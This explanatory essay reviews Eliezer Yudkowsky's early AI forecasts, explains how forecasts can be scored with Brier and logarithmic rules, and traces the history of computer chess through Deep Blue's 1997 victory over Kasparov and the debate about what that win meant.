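# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early predictions about AI, the chess milestone, and what happened since

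## Who Yudkowsky is, and how a prediction about AI can be scored

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and human reasoning. He is self-taught and has written online about machines smarter than people since his teens. In 2000 he co-founded a research organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to bring such machines about sooner. He later came to think they would probably kill everyone, and now campaigns to stop anyone from building them. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made that case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

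Yudkowsky's predictions about AI go back to 1996, a year before IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Readers can compare thirty years of his statements with events, but this is difficult, partly because the statements are of different kinds and few of them included numbers.

### From hastening superhuman AI to opposing it

In 1996 Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so climbs far past human ability. He recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical essay, that he knew at once he would spend his life creating one. Someone then asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. His own code of ethics seemed to him a product of his intelligence, so he concluded that a far greater intelligence would have far better ethics. On that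 assumption there was little reason to wait. MIRI, in its published history, gives "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI" as the goal with which Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it, under the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ("Singularity" was the usual word for the point at which smarter-than-human minds would transform the world.)

Yudkowsky was working on safety before he gave up his plan to build AI. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a Wired profile, reported that Yudkowsky, then 21, had spent eight months on an essay about what happens when computers become far smarter than people. He dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and seeing what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. For six years, he writes,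 he had not been "updating", that is, changing his plans as his reasons changed. He had admitted on paper that he might be making a fundamental mistake, but the possibility had never felt real to him. From then on, his rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

The institute turned most of its research to what is now called alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that fit human values. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, which grew into the discussion site LessWrong. The institute took its present name in 2013. By 2020 its leaders doubted that they or anyone else would solve the alignment problem in time. On April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". Kraus (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review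 of the book, that Yudkowsky's pessimism has hardly changed since. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

### Why people argue over his record

Kraus calls confidence as high as 99.5 percent premature, because nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be or whether a misaligned system could seize power, but also thinks it far too early for sceptics to declare victory. Many readers cannot weigh these issues for themselves, so they defer to people who have studied them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can, considers how far they should defer to Yudkowsky. It grants that he has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, but argues from his past forecasts that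 he deserves no more deference than other able people who have studied the subject at length.

The question is older than that post. In 2008 a reader commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* to ask how much, "in Bayesian terms", Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. (Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.)

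A poor record does not make a claim false. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) concedes that a person can be overconfident and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview for Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". He said that whether a self-improving AI would advance rapidly or stall depends on facts about algorithms, which are the same whatever the temperament of the people who worry about them.

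He is right that the answer lies in the algorithms. But people who can't examine them still have to decide how worried to be, and they can use the past forecasts of whoever is warning them as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how fairly people grade the forecasts.

### Forecasts, targets and claims about mechanism

Suppose that in 1990 an engineer writes, "There is a 60 percent chance that a machine will translate a whole novel well enough to publish by the end of 2005." This is a dated forecast, a statement that an event will happen by or around a named time. On January 1, 2006, anyone can check whether such a translation exists. If the engineer had left out the 60 percent, that check would show whether the statement was true or false.

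The head of a software company writes in the same year, "We mean to have our novel translator on sale by 2005." This is a target date. If 2005 passes with nothing on sale, the company has missed its target, but its head may not have believed anything false. She may have put the odds of meeting it at one in five and chosen an ambitious date to keep the staff working. A reader can fairly criticise her planning, but needs some sign of what she expected before criticising her forecasting. In practice, targets and forecasts are often hard to tell apart, because people who run a project like to talk as if the plan were the forecast.

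Suppose a linguist writes, "Good machine translation will come from grammar rules that experts write by hand, and never from statistics on large piles of text." This is a mechanism claim, a statement about how something will come about or work, and it has no deadline. If a statistical program translates a publishable novel in 2003, the linguist is wrong, the engineer's event has happened, and the software company may or may not have met its target. If the same program arrives in 2030 instead, the linguist is still wrong, and the engineer's event has not happened in time.

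Yudkowsky made a mechanism claim of this sort to Horgan. He said AI is a software problem, so nobody can time it with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He cared only about the threshold at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he said nobody can know whether it is near or far because no graph shows progress toward it. Evidence that AI ability rises predictably with computing power would count against his point about Moore's law, and it can appear long before anyone builds a superhuman machine. His claim sets no date, so the passing of a particular year can't refute it.

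Some predictions are also conditional. The title of the 2025 book predicts what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, but leaves open when or whether anybody will. Until somebody does, readers can test only the reasoning behind the prediction.

### Calibration and two ways of keeping score

When a forecaster gives probabilities, a reader can check her calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. She is well calibrated at 70 percent if about seven in ten of the events she gave that probability happened, and overconfident at that level if only four in ten did.

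A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Suppose it rains in a town on 40 of every 100 days. A man who says "40 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. His neighbour says 70 percent on 50 of the 100 days, and it rains on 35 of them. She says 10 percent on the other 50, and it rains on 5. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative, so a scoring rule has to give her a better score.

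The Brier score does so by squaring the error. Write *p* for the stated probability, and *x* for the outcome, with *x* = 1 if the event happens and *x* = 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

A lower score is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always gets 0.25. Over the 100 days, the man with the constant forecast averages 0.24 and his neighbour averages 0.15.

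The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

Lower is better here too, though some writers drop the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. Both rules are worth using because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes that the true chance is *q* and reports *p*. Her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so reporting a higher or lower number makes her expected score worse. The same calculation for the logarithmic score also gives *p* = *q*.

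The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A wrong forecast made at 90 percent gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one made at 99.5 percent gets 0.99, which is not much worse. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 5.3. At 100 percent, the Brier score is only 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite however many later forecasts succeed. The figure that Yudkowsky gave Roose cannot be scored until the outcome is known, and nobody will be alive to score it if he is right.

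Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, estimate the chance that a robot will win a national baking contest by the end of 2035. Both think it unlikely, but Ruth says 30 percent and Omar says 5 percent. The table compares their scores with those of someone who says 50 percent.

| | Stated probability | Brier, if the robot wins | Logarithmic, if the robot wins | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it does not |
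|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Omar | 5% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The robot wins. Both experts had thought it would not, but Ruth gave that outcome six times the probability that Omar did, so she scores much better under either rule, though still worse than the coin-flipper. If she and Omar had been arguing about how fast robots were improving, the result would favour her side, even though she had also thought the robot was unlikely to win.

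### Where grading goes wrong

Most mistakes in grading a public figure start with the choice of examples. A forecaster who makes 40 predictions at 80 percent each, of which 32 come true, is perfectly calibrated. Yet a critic could list only her eight failures, and an admirer only her successes, without writing anything false. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* calls its own examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller overview would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky, but offers them in the hope that they suffice to show a mixed record. They can show that, but not how often he is wrong, which requires a count of everything he predicted. The remedy is to fix the list of predictions before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every forecast in a given set of documents.

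The choice of starting year also determines which predictions are counted. Yudkowsky has disavowed what he wrote before 2003, and his record looks different if those years are included. He also began publishing very young, and people can still read those pages, whereas many of his contemporaries left no forecasts from their teens.

Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. In an essay he last revised in 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky estimated when nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive: "My own guess would be no later than 2010." It did not arrive by then. Because he gave no probability, the grader has to supply one, and the score depends almost entirely on that number. If he meant 55 percent, his Brier score is 0.30, a little worse than a coin-flipper's. If he meant 95 percent, it is 0.90.

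Retelling can change a forecast. The Guardian says Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the passage that *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes from the essay, he gives that date for the technology's arrival. He thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain and feared that it would end in extinction, but he set no year for extinction. As Yudkowsky reminded Horgan in another context, the probability that two things both happen can never exceed the probability of either one alone, so predicting both arrival and extinction by 2010 is bolder than predicting only arrival by then.

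A single result is not enough to show who is the better forecaster. Ruth scored better than Omar on the robot in the baking contest. But suppose they give the same answers to a hundred questions of that type, and one event in ten happens. Ruth's average Brier score is then 0.13 and Omar's is about 0.09, which makes Omar the better forecaster. Even several results may be weaker evidence than they seem. If a writer derives five dates from one belief about how much computing power a mind needs, five misses may all come from the same error.

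A single result gives some evidence of a forecaster's reliability, and how much depends on how confident the prediction was. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound, so that her 90 percent predictions come true 90 percent of the time, or overconfident, so that they come true only 60 percent of the time. One success raises the chance that she is sound from 50 to 60 percent, while one failure cuts it to 20 percent. The imbalance is much greater for predictions made with 99.5 percent confidence. If a sound forecaster fails once in 200 such predictions and an overconfident one fails once in five, one failure multiplies the odds that she is overconfident by 40, while one success raises the odds that she is sound by only about a quarter.

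## Chess as a test of machine intelligence, and how Deep Blue's victory was received, 1950 to 1999

On May 11, 1997, Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match. People had spent forty years predicting that event or ruling it out, and their forecasts are easy to check because its date is exact. Some of them also believed that a machine could play chess that well only if it were intelligent in other ways too. That was a claim about how a machine could win, and Deep Blue's victory tested it. In 1999, Yudkowsky gave his assessment of what the machine had done.

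### Why researchers chose chess

Early computer scientists liked chess because its rules are exact, a program needs no eyes or hands to play it, and the result shows who played better. Many people also took skill at chess as a sign of intellect. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s, before he had a computer to run it, and worked out its moves with pencil and paper. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the Deep Blue match, reports that he hoped such machines would help him understand the human brain. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, admitted in 1949 that computer chess had no practical importance, but he hoped it would "act as a wedge" in attacking more significant problems.

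In a 1950 paper, Shannon described two kinds of chess program. A Type A program examines every possible sequence of moves to a fixed depth, an approach now known as brute force. A Type B program uses rules of thumb to pick out promising moves and looks further only at those. Shannon thought Type A impractical. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 30⁶ positions, or about 730 million.

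Type B also seemed closer to the way people play. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud over positions from tournament games. Masters and grandmasters went straight to the good possibilities, and analysed no more of them than the players just below them did. If a strong program had to do the same, building one would show how human judgment works, and what researchers learned might carry over to vision or language.

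Match results soon cast doubt on this. In the 1960s a Type A program from Moscow beat a Type B program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a nine-month match by telegraph. Later Belle, a machine built by two Bell Laboratories scientists with special chess circuits, convincingly won a championship playoff. The survey *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) calls Belle's win perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and adds that AI researchers still did not readily accept the idea.

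### Forecasts of a machine champion

Herbert Simon, who helped write an early chess program called NSS, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the forecast in 1958. NSS was weak enough to lose to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, though he was a much weaker player than the world champion.

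Chess players also made forecasts, several of which the chess historian Edward Winter reprints in *Chess and Computers*. In 1963, three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. In 1982, participants at the North American Computer Chess Championship shared their guesses on the evening of the last round. The table lists these forecasts with some later ones.

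| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will beat the champion within ten years | It took 40 years |
| Yuri Averbakh | 1963 | In about 35 years machines will compete with masters and even grandmasters | A machine first beat a grandmaster in a tournament after 25 years |
| Vasily Smyslov | 1963 | A machine cannot play better chess than a man | Wrong |
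| David Bronstein | 1963 | People and machines will have separate championships by 2000 | Right |
| Monroe Newborn | 1982 | A program could become champion within five years | It took 15 years |
| Mike Valvo | 1982 | About ten years | It took 15 years |
| Kathe and Dan Spracklen | 1982 | Fifteen years | Right to the year |
| Ken Thompson | 1982 | More than twenty years until a program beats all comers | One close match in 1997 does not settle it |
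| Garry Kasparov | 1989 | No machine will ever beat him | One did so eight years later |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | By 1998 | Right |

Kurzweil, an American inventor, is usually credited with the last of these because of his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, but others made similar predictions. The most common view at the 1982 tournament was that a program would be champion by 2000 or shortly after. During the 1997 match, the computer scientist Joseph Traub wrote that the rate of improvement had pointed to a machine champion by the late 1990s. Farber forwarded his message to a mailing list (*Deep Blue*, 1997).

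Projecting a trend was no guarantee of success, however. In October 1990 members of the Deep Blue team published a graph in Scientific American on which their machine's Elo rating reached 3,200 by 1992. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two of them gives an expected score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's

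Kasparov was rated about 2,800. A machine rated 3,200 would be expected to score 91 percent against him, but Deep Blue scored 33 percent in 1996. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview with Horgan that year, team member Murray Campbell said that the team had never predicted a 3,200 rating for itself and that the article had carefully made the projection conditional on present trends continuing. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project had taken longer than expected.

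In another forecast, I. A. Horowitz and P. L. Rothenberg wrote in 1963 that people would probably keep the championship for centuries "in the absence of a fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Such a machine did defeat Kasparov, so a grader would count them as badly wrong only by ignoring that condition. They seem not to have expected the machine soon, though.

Two of the sceptics also said what a machine champion would have to be like. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Kasparov went further in 1989, after beating one of Deep Blue's predecessors. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, which he said was impossible. This claim is stronger than his "never"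 because it links chess to other abilities, so a machine that beat him but could do nothing else would refute it.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

A chess program treats the game as a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each of the opponent's replies branches again. The whole tree is too large for any program to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores each position there, with higher scores better for the machine.

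The machine then works backwards by a rule called minimax, which assumes that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. A position therefore has the value of its best continuation for the machine if the machine is to move, and of its worst if the opponent is. Suppose the machine has three possible moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each.

| Machine's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | What the move guarantees |
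|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | skipped | skipped | +1 at most |
| C | +6 | +2 | skipped | +2 at most |

The program scores all three replies to A. A good opponent would choose the one that leaves +3, so A guarantees +3. The first reply to B leaves +1, so the opponent can limit the machine to +1 or less. That is already worse than A, so the program skips the other replies to B. The first reply to C leaves +6, but the second leaves +2, which is also worse than A, so the program skips the third. It plays A, the same move pure minimax would choose, after scoring six positions instead of nine.

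Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the machine can already guarantee, here +3, and beta is the corresponding limit the opponent can already enforce, which matters in deeper trees. Pruning saves the most when the program examines good moves first. If it had looked at the +2 reply to C before the +6 one, it would have needed to score only five positions. With *b* moves in each position and a depth of *d*, minimax alone scores *b*^*d* positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 2*b*^(*d*/2). For 30 moves and a depth of six, that reduces the count from about 730 million to about 54,000.

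No program orders moves perfectly, but simple rules help. Deep Blue's designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, explain in *Deep Blue* (2001) that its chips tried captures first, starting with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones. In three minutes the machine could examine every line to an average depth of about 12 plies (a ply is one move by one side).

Deep Blue's designers thought that a uniform search would not be enough, however fast it was. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked much further ahead. They therefore made Deep Blue follow some lines far beyond the normal depth. When one side made a threat and the other had only one or two good answers, the program gave the line credit for that pair of moves. Once a line had enough credit, the program extended the search there. It tracked credit separately for each player,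 because giving credit freely to both would have made the search grow without end. These extensions typically reduced the search depth everywhere else by about two plies.

The scores at the ends of the lines came from an evaluation function. In simplified form it is a weighted sum:

Score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures a feature of the position, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Deep Blue had more than 8,000 features. For example, it gave a rook extra value for standing on a file (a column of the board), but less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and even less if another piece protected that pawn. The team set most of these features by hand, with help from grandmasters.

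Deep Blue's search ran on 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, 16 to each processor. One processor searched the first few levels of the tree and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few more levels. The chips then searched the last levels and calculated the scores. Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that the whole machine averaged 126 million positions a second over the longer searches of the 1997 match. The figure of 200 million usually given in news reports was typical only of quiet positions. Deep Blue also had a library of about 4,000 opening positions and a database of endings with five or fewer pieces.

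### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. That version had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. Deep Blue won the first game, which Johannes Fischer (2026), in *30 years ago*, describes as the first win by a computer over a reigning champion at classical time limits. The match was tied 2–2 after four games, and Kasparov won the last two to take it 4–2.

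The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order and resigned after Deep Blue's nineteenth move. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

The second game shaped opinion the most. Kasparov steered it into a closed position, in which pawns block most lines of attack and long-term planning usually matters more than calculation. He offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take. Deep Blue did not take it and slowly improved its position until he resigned. The next day, people following the match on the internet showed that he could have drawn. Kasparov began to hint that a person had intervened and demanded the machine's records, which IBM handed over only after the match. No evidence of interference has emerged.

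Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6, or 58 percent, corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points. Six games are far too few to measure such a small difference. The match showed that a machine could compete with the best player in the world, but not that it was clearly stronger, so it is hard to judge whether Thompson's forecast about a program that beats every opponent was right.

### Alarm, indifference and "disappearing AI"

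Newsweek had billed the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". The most alarmed response came two weeks after the match ended, in the columnist Charles Krauthammer's *Be Afraid* (1997), an essay written for the Weekly Standard and now carried by the Washington Examiner. He saw the second game as "the lightning flash that shows us the terrors to come".

Krauthammer argued that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test for chess, though he called the restriction to chess "a very big caveat". Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether an examiner could tell its answers from a person's, and grandmasters said that if they had not known who was playing, they would have taken Deep Blue for a great human player. Joseph Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, had said that the team made no effort to imitate human thought, so Krauthammer inferred that humanlike play had emerged from calculation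 alone. He reasoned that brains are also made of simple parts, so other mental abilities could emerge in the same way with enough computing power. He guessed that more general intelligence might take decades more progress in computer speed and power, and that self-awareness might take a few centuries after that.

The claim that Deep Blue's subtlety came from calculation alone is weak, because grandmasters had helped the team choose and weigh thousands of features, many in response to mistakes the machine had made in 1996. The programmers had put a great deal of human chess knowledge into the chips, though they had not copied the way people think.

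Philosophers who had long criticised AI were not impressed. John Searle told Hoekenga that Deep Blue was "of zero philosophical or psychological interest", and that he had not felt diminished by cars that outrun people. Hubert Dreyfus denied that it was a step toward humanlike intelligence, comparing it to an ape that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, was more generous. He wrote about the match for the New York Times and suggested that the machine was "a little bit intelligent". The longer version of his article is *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

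AI researchers disagreed about whether Deep Blue's victory was an achievement of their field. IBM said in a list of questions and answers that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Larry Taylor, who described himself as an AI researcher, called this ridiculous in a message in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997). He wrote that few problems had been more closely identified with AI since the 1950s than chess, and now that his field had won, "don't take it away from us!" AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held a workshop on the match that year, and the papers in its *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Does Deep Blue use AI?", "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". In the first of these, Richard Korf of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a method can count as AI even if people don't think that way, and worried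 that the field would otherwise be left with only its failures.

Once a machine can do a task, people stop counting it as a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this problem "disappearing AI" or the AI effect. Henry Lieberman of MIT gave Hoekenga the example of software that reads printed text. Reading printed text began as a hard problem in AI, but people no longer thought of the software as AI once it came free with every scanner. He compared this change to a magic trick that stops seeming magical when the audience sees how it works. Tan had described the same process to Horgan in 1996 without complaint: "Before you understand the problem, you call it AI". Once you understand it, he said, you can reduce it to an algorithm.

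### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky took part in the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Its members had followed the match, and one of them forwarded a preview, *Kasparov vs Deep Blue*, in May 1997. Yudkowsky's comment came more than two years later, on September 1, 1999, in a discussion of a technical paper. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, granted that the machine had some new ideas about the shape of the search tree, such as following single lines up to 60 moves ahead. "But in the end it was simply brute force that crushed Kasparov," he wrote. The feat "cannot be compared to cognition", because it was "an autonomic process that happened to play chess". (Autonomic processes, such as the heartbeat, run without thought.)

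Yudkowsky is not known to have made any forecast about a machine becoming chess champion, so he can't be scored on that question as Simon, Kasparov and the Spracklens can. He gave his judgment of how Deep Blue worked only after its victory, and the list's archive appears to hold no other post by him about chess.

Another member, Robert Bradbury, objected at once. Spike Jones (1999), in a reply headed *Re: Cognution*, quotes Bradbury as saying that by this standard much of what he did himself, such as choosing a line of code, driving or even talking, would not be cognition either. The objection is fair, because people do many skilled things without being aware of any reasoning, and a standard that excludes automatic processes would exclude much of human thought. Yudkowsky could have answered that a mind differs from Deep Blue in the range of things it can learn to do, but he did not say so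 in his short post.

Krauthammer and Yudkowsky also used different tests. Krauthammer judged the machine by its moves, and Yudkowsky by the process that produced them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, accepted both considerations. According to *Deep Blue--Part III* (Price, 1998), a report of a talk given that year, Hsu said one could argue that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test limited to chess, but he did not think this made it intelligent.

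### Was it only brute force?

Deep Blue's search speed supports Yudkowsky's description. It examined more than a hundred million positions a second, compared with perhaps two or three for Kasparov. Hoane told Horgan that techniques for imitating human judgment had "failed miserably". The designers had also begun with speed in mind. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster.

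After the 1996 defeat, the Deep Blue team decided that the machine searched well enough. For the 1997 match, they spent the vast majority of their time on a new evaluation function, raising the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000. Slides about the chip for the Hot Chips engineering conference list "Chip speed is secondary" as part of the design philosophy and give the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books. Campbell and colleagues write that they wanted the search to be "highly non-uniform", while still checking every line to a reasonable minimum depth as insurance against simple errors.

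Between the two matches the machine became faster and its evaluation improved, and during the second Kasparov lost his nerve, so the effect of each change cannot be isolated from the results. Later chess programs provide better evidence. In a reference entry written years afterwards, Yudkowsky and Rogstad note that modern algorithms play much better chess with much less computing power (*Deep Blue*). Speed is therefore only one way to play well, and Deep Blue relied on it heavily because its methods of selecting and scoring positions were crude by later standards. "Simply brute force" is a reasonable summary of how the machine differed from Kasparov, but it leaves out the human chess knowledge that the team spent most of its last year adding.

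### Did the method carry over to other tasks?

Shannon had hoped that chess would open the way to more important problems. Deep Blue's method did carry over to other board games. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists a family of improvements to game-tree search and counts game-playing programs among AI's most successful and visible results. But Campbell said in 1996 that people were so far ahead of machines at Go that a contest wasn't interesting.

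Minimax was much harder to apply outside games, because it needs a complete list of legal moves, exact knowledge of what each one leads to, and a way to score the result. Chess provides all three. A program that recognises a hand in a photograph has no list of moves to search. Just before the rematch, David Stork, a specialist in pattern recognition, wrote for IBM's website that a win for Deep Blue would end the period in which brute force solved interesting problems in AI. He thought researchers would then have to turn to problems that needed pattern recognition and strategy.

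Stork was right that game-tree search would not solve vision. The wider claim that fast hardware had already made its contribution has held up less well, because the pattern-learning systems that later succeeded also used enormous amounts of computing power. Researchers learned little from Deep Blue's search algorithm about how to build a more general mind, so Yudkowsky had good reason to discount it as a step in that direction. But that didn't mean computing power would matter little once somebody found a more general algorithm.

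### A moved goalpost or a correct reading?

Those who called the victory narrow may have been changing their standard for intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) observes that chess had been treated as a sign of thinking but suddenly became less important to the debate once Deep Blue won. It cites Hofstadter's argument that when machines acquire an ability, people dismiss it as merely mechanical to keep humanity distinct.

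The charge that people changed their standards after Deep Blue won is easiest to test against what they said beforehand. Fourteen months before the victory, Tan told Horgan, "This chess project is not AI", and Campbell said that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. In an article dated May 3, 1997, which Farber (1997) forwarded in *Economist on Deep Blue*, The Economist mocked the idea that beating Kasparov would be a leap forward for AI. None of them had to change their standards when Deep Blue won. Yudkowsky left no known statement from before the match, so it is unclear whether he changed his.

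In 1989, Garry Kasparov said that a machine able to beat him could write the best plays. By the time of MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When* (2022), he was calling Deep Blue as intelligent as an alarm clock, though one that cost ten million dollars. He was right to change his mind. Deep Blue could not read a sentence, so its victory in May 1997 showed that champion-level chess did not require the abilities needed to write literature.

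But people who had wrongly thought that only a general intelligence could beat Kasparov should have become less sure of the same intuition about driving or writing. Jones drew this lesson on the Extropians list in 1999. He wrote that chess players had come to see that their own brains were running some kind of algorithm, so they would find it easy to believe that computers would eventually, and probably soon, drive cars, recognise faces, develop software and write poetry. He gave no date, but computers now do all of these things.

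Kasparov came to think that he and others had missed an early sign in the single game he lost in 1996. In the 2022 interview, he said this was the result that really mattered, because it showed that chess was just another closed system that faster computers would inevitably crack. He said that people can compete with machines at a task for only a very short time, after which machines are superior forever. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he had already turned to the idea of people and machines playing as partners.

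Kasparov still doubts that machines will replace people. In a 2026 Washington Post interview, the journalist Damir Marusic asked him whether recent progress had changed his view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Kasparov replied that the past six months had increasingly confirmed it, according to a Greek translation, Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026). He credited AI's progress mainly to greater computing power, said that this was not enough, and argued that the people who prophesy superintelligence don't know what intelligence is any more than he does. In excerpts that Friedel published in English in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), he also said that the danger comes from people, who "still have a monopoly on evil". In his essay that September, *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for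 AI* (2026), he praises AI's uses in medicine and transport and dismisses predictions that it will soon end the world as "light on specifics".

Kasparov's position is now much harder to test than it was in 1989, when he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him and asked whether the interviewer could imagine one writing a novel or conducting the interview. Deep Blue beat him within eight years, and chatbots can now conduct an interview. In 2026 he said that recognising a face was extraordinarily hard for machines, although ordinary phones do it every day. His claim that human and machine intelligence differ in kind cannot be tested in the same way, because it does not specify a task at which a machine's success would disprove it.

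## Yudkowsky's dates and plans for superhuman AI, 1996 to 2005

Between 1996 and 2001, Yudkowsky gave more than half a dozen dates for superhuman AI, but he made no known forecast about chess. Some of these dates were forecasts, and others were dates by which he hoped to build such an AI himself. He also described his design at length, so readers can compare it with the AI systems companies have built since.

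### When computers design faster computers

Yudkowsky's first argument was about hardware. Engineers had been doubling the speed of computers about every two years. In November 1996, when he was 17, he asked the Extropians mailing list to consider what would happen once AIs did the engineers' job. He assumed that each doubling took two years of work, which a machine thinking twice as fast as a person would finish in one calendar year. Each doubling would therefore come sooner than the one before.

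He made the same argument in an essay that was online by the end of that month and that he revised for years. The May 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), still opened with the question of what happens when computer-based AIs do the research. The table follows the argument from the point where AIs think as fast as people.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Years since AIs matched people | Speed compared with a person |
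|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 times |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024 times |

The intervals form a series that never ends but has a finite sum:

*S* = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So *S*/2 = *S* − 2, and *S* = 4. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. After *t* years the speed is 4/(4 − *t*) times that of a person. The formula divides by zero at *t* = 4, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

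In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with setting out this "speed explosion" in 1985, and quotes Yudkowsky's version, which he calls succinct. Chalmers says that physics would stop the process before it reached infinity, but that human thought is probably far from the physical limits. Machines might therefore go far beyond people before the doublings ended.

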